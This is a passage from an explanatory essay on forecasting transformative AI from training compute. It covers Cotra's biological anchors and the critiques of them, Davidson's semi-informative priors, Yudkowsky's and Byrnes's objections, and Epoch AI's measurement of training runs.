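Cotra treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default and saw an 80% chance that it, or something requiring less compute, would work. She gave the most weight to medium horizons because she thought some combination of shortcuts was quite likely to cut the horizon by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Anchors requiring less compute than the medium-horizon one have 35% of the total weight, as do the possibilities requiring more, so the middle of the combined distribution is close to the medium-horizon estimate. This helps explain why, as Alexander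 reports, keeping only that anchor barely changes the forecast.

Cotra corrected the lifetime anchor to account for what companies could already afford. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute, or somewhat more, were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one. Cotra therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts from there up to 10^27, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's.

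If algorithmic efficiency has grown two- to sixfold a year since 2020, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, a recent run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to between about 6 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms. That range runs roughly from the lifetime median to the short-horizon median.

The evolution figure comes from three rough numbers. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds. She assumed that about 10^21 animals with tiny nervous systems were alive at any moment, based on estimates for nematodes, a group of small worms. She credited each with 10^4 FLOP per second, since one well-studied nematode has about 7,500 synapses. So:

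10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Leaving out larger animals makes little difference to the estimate. Seven billion human brains, each running at 10^15 FLOP per second, together perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25, and humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

### Objections to the anchors

Several critics think the evolution anchor leaves out a large amount of compute, because it doesn't include simulating the environment in which animals evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects their estimates. Nuño Sempere's estimate for simulating an environment, from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP, is negligible compared with Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for the anchor. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60 FLOP. Ege Erdil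 calculated that the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could power 10^45 FLOP at the physical limit of efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt redid this calculation with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10^40 FLOP, about a fifth of Cotra's figure.

These estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution actually used from the computation people would need to reproduce the process with modern simulations. An engineer would have no reason to simulate every molecule. Another objection is that intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so evolution on Earth may have been unusually lucky. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil's version of this argument could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

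Cotra's main answer is that machine learning already does much better than evolution. By her count, the AlphaStar run used less computation than animal nervous systems performed in one second. If machine learning were only as efficient as evolution, the program should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Designers could also use smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability than nature did. She thought one could defend a 25% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, but not 50%. Raising the evolution figure mostly moves its 10% weight into the last row of the table, where Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, and leaves the other anchors unchanged.

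One objection to the lifetime anchor is that evolution may have given babies a feel for faces, objects and language that an untrained network lacks. Cotra agreed, and this was one of her reasons for multiplying the brain's 10^24 FLOP by 1,000. She still found the anchor unlikely, because existing models needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime and because a requirement this low would have meant that investors were badly undervaluing AI companies.

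The genome anchor is harder to defend. The model would have only 750 million parameters, so each would have to account for more than 10 million FLOP per subjective second, compared with at most 1,000 in Cotra's range for ordinary networks. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* dismisses the idea as making no sense. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a network and kept the anchor mainly as a guess at how much a model has to learn over long horizons. Her video game example is evidence against even this use of the anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so the anchor implies that training a model to learn games quickly should have cost only a few million dollars, but researchers had tried without success.

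The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight, so the forecast depends mostly on whether a network with somewhat more computing power than the brain would be capable enough. The brain shows that a system with about that much computing power can do the work, but not that training would find one. Cotra replied that simple training methods had already produced many useful abilities, including language, and that she saw no strong reason to expect these methods to fail at larger scale. She added that her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong. This is weak support because there is no agreed way to compare GPT-3 with a bee. Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a new paradigm to make such comparisons irrelevant.

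The economist David Roodman reviewed the report in April 2020, and his main criticism in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* was of its "ecumenical" approach. How the anchors are combined affects the answer. If they were independent, noisy measurements of the same number, the standard method would give more weight to the more precise ones, and the resulting distribution would be narrower than any single anchor's. Cotra instead treated them as rival hypotheses, so her final distribution is about as wide as the disagreement between them. That seems the better choice, since the lifetime and evolution medians differ by a factor of at least 10^13 and cannot both be close to the truth.

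Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he read the anchors as limits on when transformative AI might arrive. On this reading, the exact weights matter less than the two ends of the range. The upper end depends on the assumption that repeating evolution's computation would be enough to produce transformative AI, and the lower end was already close to what companies could afford in 2020.

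## How the reports turned a compute requirement into a date

Cotra's anchors gave a range of possible compute requirements. To turn these requirements into dates, she estimated how much effective compute a developer could afford for a single training run in each year up to 2100. The probability of transformative AI by 2040, for instance, is the probability that the requirement is no larger than what a developer could afford by then.

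In 2020 the required compute was far too expensive to buy. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 review of *Biological Anchors*. At that price, a training run at the medium-horizon anchor's median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $3 × 10^17. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* put the cost of such a run at around a million trillion dollars, much more than all the wealth in the world.

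### Prices, budgets and efficiency

*Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra modelled each factor in effective compute (spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency) as a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. She therefore had to choose a growth rate and a ceiling for each.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, half as many as it had fallen in the previous 60 years. Prices had recently been halving only every three to four years, but she expected new chips to restore the older trend. She listed improvements that could make compute 144 times cheaper in about 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from economies of scale and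 from slower change in chip designs, which lets manufacturers and buyers spread their costs over more years. This total is somewhat short of the trend, since halving every 2.5 years would make compute 256 times cheaper over the same period. Cotra acknowledged that the hardware forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

For spending, she started from the roughly $1 million that DeepMind spent on AlphaStar and extrapolated recent growth to reach $1 billion by 2025. She then assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, with GDP growing about 3% a year. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took around 0.5% of American GDP for about four years, and she expected advanced AI to be worth more than either.

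She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, with total gains capped at one to five orders of magnitude depending on the anchor. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, in which efficiency doubled about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but could not yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

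Multiplying the central values, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years and the ceilings left out, gives a rough version of her projection:

| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Efficiency (2020 = 1) | Affordable effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 million | 10^17 | 1 | 10^23 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 16 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
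| 2040 | $180 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 256 | 1.2 × 10^33 |

Spending would reach 1% of American GDP in the early 2040s, and effective compute would pass the medium-horizon median around 2045. Cotra's model reaches that median later, because its curves start to level off well before their ceilings and its cap on efficiency gains can be as low as a factor of ten.

### The forecast and its caveats

The full model gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052, and Epoch AI notes that Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Much of the 22% probability that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100 comes from the evolution anchor, the long-horizon anchor and the possibility that every anchor is too low, because the compute required under those hypotheses may stay unaffordable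 all century.

Cotra thought the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, because regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could delay it even after the compute became affordable. She thought it understated the chance more than 50 years ahead, because by then researchers would probably have found approaches other than enlarging the systems of 2020. She therefore considered the model probably most useful for the years in between, as Karnofsky notes.

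*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and efficiency. She spent the least on efficiency, and acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates at which prices fall and efficiency improves. A range for each would have given more weight to both early and late dates.

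Other critics were suspicious of the date itself. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put advanced AI about 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts and found that it fit poorly unless he left out every prediction later than 2100.

Alexander found it odd that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050 even though their compute requirements differed so much. Exponential growth explains most of this. At Cotra's rates for the years after 2025, affordable effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so developers could afford a requirement ten times larger only about two and a half years later, and one a thousand times larger less than eight years later.

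### How the growth rate changes the date

The same arithmetic makes the forecast very sensitive to the growth rate. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares the rates Cotra and Davidson assumed with rates measured later, drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox that used Epoch AI's data. By this comparison, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

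At a constant rate, the time needed to close a gap is:

years = orders of magnitude ÷ log10(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the medium-horizon median is 11 orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold annual growth (0.556 orders of magnitude a year) and about 11 years at 10.7-fold growth (1.03 orders of magnitude a year). Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from 2040 to 2031 with no change in the requirement. To reach 2031 at the slower rate, Cotra would have had to lower the requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

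The assumed figure of 3.6 summarizes a growth rate that changes over time. Multiplied together, Cotra's rates give nearly sevenfold growth a year until 2025, while spending rises fastest, and about 2.5-fold a year afterwards. The average from 2020 to 2035 is about 3.5-fold a year. If growth had been 2.5-fold a year throughout, closing the gap would take 28 years.

Algorithmic efficiency accounts for most of the difference between the assumed and measured rates. The measured 10.7 combines threefold growth in efficiency with 3.6-fold growth in physical compute. The forecasters had assumed 3.6-fold growth for the two combined, with efficiency growing only about 30% a year. Correcting efficiency alone shortens the 20 years to 12, while correcting physical compute alone shortens them to about 16. Part of the growth in physical compute came from longer training runs, which the forecasters had left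 out.

Growth at 10.7-fold a year can't continue indefinitely, however, because it depends partly on rising spending. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from $1 billion to 1% of American GDP in about six years, and after that it could grow only as fast as the economy. *Transformative AI and Compute* cites a 2018 estimate by Ryan Carey that the trend in spending would reach this limit within 3.5 to 10 years. Assuming a constant growth rate is therefore safer when the gap is a few orders of magnitude than when it is eleven.

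In his 2022 review, Alexander had tried his own inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet and found that they made little difference, moving the median only from 2052 to about 2065. He changed the weights on the anchors, lowered the limit on spending to 0.1% of GDP and assumed slower economic growth. He also had compute prices halve every 3.5 years and efficiency double every 1.5 years. But his faster progress in algorithms more than offset his slower progress in hardware, with the two together giving about 1.9-fold growth a year, compared with 1.7-fold at Cotra's rates. The test did not show what would happen if several rates were wrong in the same direction, as the later data suggested they had been.

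### The Moore's law objection

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is strictly the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but people often use the name for any steady fall in the price of computing. If compute keeps getting cheaper, almost any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even one as large as the evolution anchor. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the model's probability for 2100 fell from 78% to 52% if hardware improved by only about three orders of magnitude, and to 34% if it did not improve at all.

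In his retrospective, Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first, and that the model was still useful for calculating a date from them. He added that advanced AI now seemed likely to arrive before Moore's law broke down, in which case the assumption would not have mattered much.

The comparison with a meteor is unconvincing, since a slowdown in chip improvement is a much more ordinary possibility and would remove more than half of the model's probability for 2100. Alexander's second point is stronger, because in the rough projection above, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of only 16 by 2030, while higher spending contributes a factor of nearly 6,000. If prices had stopped falling in 2020, the estimate for 2030 would be only about 16 times lower. The objection is therefore serious for the end of the century but fairly minor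 for the next decade or so. Cotra also did not assume that transistors would keep improving as they had, since they account for only a factor of 3 in her list of improvements.

Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander agrees that this forecast was the model's biggest error.

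### Compute as a count of attempts

Davidson used compute differently in a 2021 Open Philanthropy report on what he called semi-informative priors. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He asked what probability someone should give to success in the coming years if all they knew about AI since the field began in 1956 was how much effort had gone into it and that nobody had yet succeeded.

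The method generalizes Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. It treats the history of AI as a series of failed trials. If f is the probability of success on the first trial, then after n failures the probability of success on the next is:

1 ÷ (1/f + n)

Laplace's own rule sets f at one half, which would have meant a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. Davidson thought 1/300 was more reasonable, judging by other ambitious research goals. If each calendar year is one trial, there had been about 65 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1 in 365. Over the 16 years to 2036, the total chance is about 4%.

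Counting each calendar year as one trial treats a year in which the field stagnates the same as one in which it booms. Davidson therefore also tried other definitions of a trial, including one based on the work of researchers and one in which each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run counts as a trial. On the compute definition, a tenfold increase is about 230 trials, however long it takes. A year of fivefold growth adds about 160 trials, and a year without growth adds none. Each of these trials has a much smaller chance of success than a calendar year, and Davidson set that chance partly by using the lifetime and evolution anchors from Bio Anchors.

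This moved probability towards the years when developers were expected to scale up fastest, which raised the near-term estimates. It also made a method designed to use very little information depend on forecasts of prices and spending, and on some of Cotra's biological comparisons. The agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence.

Across the different definitions, Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. For 2100 it was 20%, far below Cotra's 78%. In Cotra's model, developers eventually meet most of the candidate requirements if compute keeps growing, whereas Davidson's has no such requirement, and each failed trial lowers the estimated chance that the next will succeed.

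## Whether enough compute would suffice without new insight

The dates in Bio Anchors and in Davidson's later model depend on the assumption that some amount of compute would have been enough to build the forecast AI with the methods of 2020, and that later ideas only reduce that amount. This lets a forecaster measure any new idea by how much it reduces the compute required. Davidson lists the assumption among the limitations of his framework.

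Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes Epoch AI, which defines the effective compute gained from an innovation as "the equivalent increase in scale that would be needed to match" the same performance without it. If the older method would stop improving before it reached that performance, no increase in scale would be enough, and the innovation's gain could not be expressed as an amount of compute.

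Taken literally, the assumption is almost trivially true. *Biological Anchors* reports Cotra's point that someone with no idea how to build a mind could rerun evolution until something clever appeared. A program could also play perfect Go by searching every possible continuation, given vastly more compute than exists. Alexander's review parodies this reasoning with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The Moon travels through space, so he extrapolates the growth of ocean liners and finds that they will be as big as the Moon in 2052. When someone objects that he needs rockets, he replies that one could stand a ship on its end and climb up it, and that better designs merely make this more efficient.

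For a forecast, then, the amount of compute that would be enough must also be one that somebody might buy. Cotra thought there was roughly an even chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the assumption in an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the date of advanced AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the available compute, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much compute each level requires, and either gap is enough to make their predicted date unreliable.

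His main example is Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. They did so in 2008, but nobody knew how to turn one into a mind. (Paul Christiano replied that Moravec's book seemed to allow until about 2030, so Yudkowsky was being a little uncharitable.)

Cotra's model does include better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought it misrepresented them. He expected researchers to take "some route that you don't know how to take", one that used computation differently, rather than train the brain-sized network she described with less compute. He tested her view against past systems. If ideas halve the compute requirement every two to three years, then the methods of 2017, without the transformer, should have matched the 2019 language model GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and the methods of 2006 should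 have produced professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

Yudkowsky did not believe either claim. In 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. The winning 2007 submission for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 models because there was no standard way to improve a single model by giving it more compute.

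The test is a little unfair to Cotra, whose halving time was a forecast for transformative AI and was longer than the 16 months measured for image classifiers. At the 16-month rate, the Go program would have about 180 times AlphaGo's compute, which makes the claim less absurd but still doubtful. Cotra also considered breakthroughs separately from steady progress, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. A breakthrough would take training from "impossible" to "broadly feasible", but it still enters the model as a reduction in the compute required.

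Yudkowsky argued that if methods can change this much, estimates of the brain's computation do not constrain when advanced AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects advanced AI to appear once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He thought comparing computation was just as bad, and seemed more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use computation. Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI had improved steadily with power and had begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. He believed something like this had happened with computation. His reply is a good defence of using compute to measure progress, but a weaker defence of using the brain to estimate how much compute advanced AI needs.

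Yudkowsky also made a concession that narrows the disagreement. He wrote that in 1960, someone with an unlimited computer could perhaps have produced advanced AI by running a huge evolutionary contest between programs, using about 10^43 operations, and that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, had since reduced that number by ten orders of magnitude. He offered this only as "a clever argument" for people who insisted on biological comparisons, but it makes the convertibility assumption, since it treats compute as a substitute for the ideas missing in 1960 and later ideas as reducing the compute needed. His remaining objection is that nobody can tell in advance when new ideas will next reduce the compute needed, or by how much.

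### Upper bounds and moving targets

Cotra and Karnofsky could accept much of this, because they considered the date when training one giant model becomes affordable a soft upper bound. Cotra also saw reasons for delay, and ended up treating her date as a central estimate.

The bound holds only if existing methods would work given enough compute. Yudkowsky suspected they would not. He expected the exact GPT architecture, enlarged to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, to stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy replies that he cannot also call Cotra's dates predictably too late, since AI might take longer if existing methods fail. Yudkowsky admitted "some justice" in this and separated his two claims. He thought the biological estimate was of little use for predicting dates, which alone gives no reason to expect AI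 earlier than Cotra did. He expected it earlier for separate reasons.

Commenters on the essay defended compute as a measure of progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also contributed core ideas to Davidson's model, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of AI researchers had grown by only a few. More compute also helps researchers find better methods, since they can run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether compute could be the full explanation, asking if a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program with hand-written replies, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

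Mark Xu answered that every algorithm improves with compute only over a certain range. Within an old algorithm's range, a new one is only modestly better, but it keeps improving after the old one stops. If new algorithms keep arriving in time, performance continues to rise smoothly with compute, and a forecaster can extrapolate the curve. Kosoy granted that this could justify using biological figures as upper bounds, but found it suspicious that one smooth relation would persist across very different algorithms.

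Xu's model is plausible, but it replaces the assumption that the methods of 2020 are sufficient with the assumption that researchers will discover their successors on schedule.

In chess, the measured gain from better algorithms depends heavily on the level of play chosen for the comparison. Christiano described an experiment comparing a modern program with Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion. Modern algorithms would have won the 1995 championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more at that level of play. But Christiano added that the old algorithms basically could not be scaled up to the standard of 2015, so no practical amount of compute could have replaced the new ideas at that level.

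### Twelve more orders of magnitude

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) made the dispute concrete by asking whether somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020 if all computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind could then have used 10^35 FLOP on a project instead of the 10^23 it used on AlphaStar.

Kokotajlo described five projects that such a budget would allow:

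- **OmegaStar:** a brain-sized version of AlphaStar, trained on some 30,000 video games and on predicting text and video.
- **Amp(GPT-7):** a language model with 10^17 parameters, whose many copies divide up tasks and check each other's work.
- **Crystal Nights:** simulated evolution in a virtual world, which would have to be a million times more efficient than Cotra's estimate for natural evolution.
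- **Skunkworks:** automated engineering, in which programs test and improve designs in very detailed simulations.
- **Neuromorph:** simulated brains based on rough scans, with a search for variations that learn well.

He put the chance that something transformative would result at 90%, and said it would be 99% if he ignored other people's disagreement. By his calculation, raising Cotra's estimate from 50% to 80% would move her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

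Rohin Shah objected to the brain simulations by pointing to the nematode *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Simulating them for a day, with 100 generations of 100 worms, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or about $3 of compute. Shah asked why nobody had made the method work for worms if it was promising for people. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify each cell individually, while a human brain has to rely on more general rules. Shah pointed out that even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost only to $300. The example suggests that researchers lacked knowledge of how to set up the simulation, which is Yudkowsky's point on a small scale.

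The other projects do not depend on copying a brain, but Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had described how to train them and largely left readers to judge what they could do. He later listed ways the extra compute might fail. One was that the scaling laws could break, as they arguably had for an older kind of recurrent network. He gave this a 20% chance within the next six orders of magnitude. His thought experiment is more useful for identifying where forecasters disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

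### A brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain to understand future AI, thinks a different algorithm could need far less compute. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

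Byrnes started from Carlsmith's count of signals crossing synapses and narrowed it to between 10^13 and 10^14 a second. He allowed one operation for each signal, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 of the PC's graphics chip. He thought the true requirement might be another hundred times lower, though he said he was giving that factor without justification. Copying neurons would be like having a laptop multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which is enormously slower than multiplying them directly.

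The estimate is for running an AI, but it can also be compared with training compute. At 10^14 FLOP per second, a brain would use about 10^23 FLOP in a person's first 32 years, a third of what GPT-3 took to train. Byrnes noted that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models, and he had no great explanation.

Cotra had given requirements this low little weight because companies had already used that much compute without producing transformative AI. But their failure shows only that the methods they used were not enough with that much compute. If Byrnes is right, companies could afford enough compute years ago but lacked a necessary idea. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar numbers. It puts a human "training run" at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, observes that networks trained with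 this much compute already have much of human intelligence, and concludes that estimates based on the brain are informative.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only when multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers, whereas activity in the brain is sparse. A brain-like program might therefore run much more slowly than expected from its FLOP count.

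Sara Hooker had described the wider problem in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks did poorly for decades and then succeeded, partly because chips designed for video games turned out to be good at the arithmetic they need. Researchers develop the ideas that run well on the machines they have. The record of scaling therefore partly reflects which methods suited graphics chips, and it is weaker evidence about methods that nobody could test at scale. Those untested methods could include a brain-like algorithm, but they could also include many bad ideas.

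In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) does not expect large language models to scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a new paradigm to reach it. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, so once the new paradigm can do anything impressive that language models cannot, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will remain before superintelligence. Sutton also expects a different kind of system to overtake language models.

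A critic commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that a simple core can still take a long time to find and refine, as the one in language models took years. The critic expected a new method to appear first in an inefficient form, on huge clusters and probably combined with language models, well before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Even a change of paradigm might then look like a bend in the existing trend. This seems the more likely course, since companies with large clusters have good reason to try a promising method early. It is not certain, because a machine may do nothing useful until its last essential part is in place.

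### Reasoning models and the record since 2020

In 2024, developers started using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering, which is the closest thing to a new paradigm since these arguments began. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that it was not the kind of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. It produced a visible kink in the trend for the length of tasks AI could do, but Cotra had not been forecasting that quantity. Alexander thinks the effect was probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. In his view, progress since 2020 has come from compute and from improvements measurable as multiples of it.

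Alexander is probably right that reasoning models belong to the old paradigm. They are still large networks trained by gradient descent, and reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. But the convertibility assumption also requires that the gain from the new training be equivalent to some increase in training compute. That increase would be 100-fold if an ordinary language model could match a reasoning model with 100 times the training compute, but there would be no equivalent if the ordinary model leveled off first, even if the two networks were similar. Alexander gives no estimate of this kind. Smooth trends don't settle the matter either, because Xu's succession of algorithms would also produce them. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which a count of training compute leaves out.

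Yudkowsky's example of a possible advance was the mixture-of-experts model. He did not expect it to go anywhere, but said that even a modest change like this would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it cut costs faster than she assumed. Such models are now widely used, and algorithmic efficiency has grown far faster than she assumed, so by that standard he was right about her dates. But Cotra's model was easy to repair. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030. If ideas do convert into compute, one would expect that changing a growth rate could fix the error.

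His prediction that GPT would level off has fared worse. Language models now complete tasks that take people hours, far beyond GPT-3's abilities. But he was talking about the exact architecture and training methods of the time, and developers have changed both. Nobody is known to have trained a model of the size he had in mind, about 3 × 10^14 parameters, so the literal prediction remains untested.

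Kokotajlo's experiment is also incomplete. The largest training runs, at over 10^26 FLOP, have covered about three of his twelve orders of magnitude in physical compute. Including better algorithms, at a two- to sixfold efficiency gain per year, raises this to between five and eight, but only if new ideas can be counted as extra compute.

A direct test would be to train an older method at much larger scale and see whether it catches up with a newer one. If it levelled off well below the newer method's performance, that would be evidence against the idea that compute can substitute for better algorithms. Repeated results like this would make effective compute a poor guide to distant milestones. If a small team reached human-level learning on modest hardware, with a method unrelated to today's networks, that would be even stronger evidence against this approach to forecasting.

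Transformative AI would count against Yudkowsky's position if it came from larger, refined versions of 2020's neural networks, at roughly the effective compute Cotra estimated. An early date alone would not refute him, because he allowed that then-current methods might succeed by 2025 and said that Cotra's model would then be wrong too. Success with scaled-up networks would also count against Byrnes if language models went on to reach superintelligence. A new paradigm would count against him too if it spent years being useful but limited while running on the world's largest clusters.

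## Epoch AI and the measurement of training compute

At the start of 2022, the best-known figure for the growth of training compute was still OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, which Amodei and Hernandez had fitted to just 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) compiled data on 123 systems dating back to 1952 and found slower growth. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that.

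Earlier studies had disagreed sharply about how fast training compute was growing. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero had three years before. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the disagreement to small samples that mixed two trends. Compute doubled every six months for most systems, but in late 2015 large companies began training a separate group of models with about a hundred times more compute, which then doubled only every ten months. The researchers picked out these large models by intuition, found a statistical rule to match afterwards, and warned that the slower growth might be noise.

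### From a dataset to an institute

The six researchers behind the study and the software developer Edu Roldán founded Epoch AI in April 2022. They wrote in *Announcing Epoch* that they wanted to clarify when and how people would develop transformative AI, which they defined much as Cotra had. Tom Davidson advised them, as did Neil Thompson, whose work on chess and Go programs had linked playing strength to computing power. Epoch's first publications included explainers of Bio Anchors and of Davidson's semi-informative priors, and Epoch later wrote the code for Davidson's takeoff model.

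Open Philanthropy was already funding Sevilla, and in June 2022 it gave Epoch $1.96 million. Epoch still depends heavily on the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our Funding* total nearly $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and make up more than 95% of the donations with a stated amount. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

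The main source of data on training compute depends on the foundation whose staff made compute central to forecasting. This is a reason for some caution, but Epoch publishes its data, and its findings have not always matched what the foundation's staff expected. Its later measurements showed that Cotra and Davidson had badly underestimated the growth of effective compute.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

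Epoch's database covers over 3,700 models. When a developer doesn't report training compute, Epoch estimates it with one of the two methods that Amodei and Hernandez introduced. It prefers to count operations, which for most language models means using the 6ND rule. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, uses the original 2017 transformer as an example. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token. Training took three times as much per token, over 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, for a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the same paper, 0.089 petaflop/s-days, is equal to 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

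The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

OpenAI has never published the details of GPT-4's training, but unofficial reports say it used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the training time at 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*. Ninety days is 7.8 × 10^6 seconds, so at 35% utilisation:

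25,000 × (7.8 × 10^6) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly 70 times the compute used for GPT-3. Assuming 30% or 50% utilisation instead changes the estimate only to 1.8 × 10^25 or 3.0 × 10^25. A wrong assumption about the chips' number format could change it much more, since an A100 is 16 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with ordinary 32-bit ones.

### Errors and undisclosed runs

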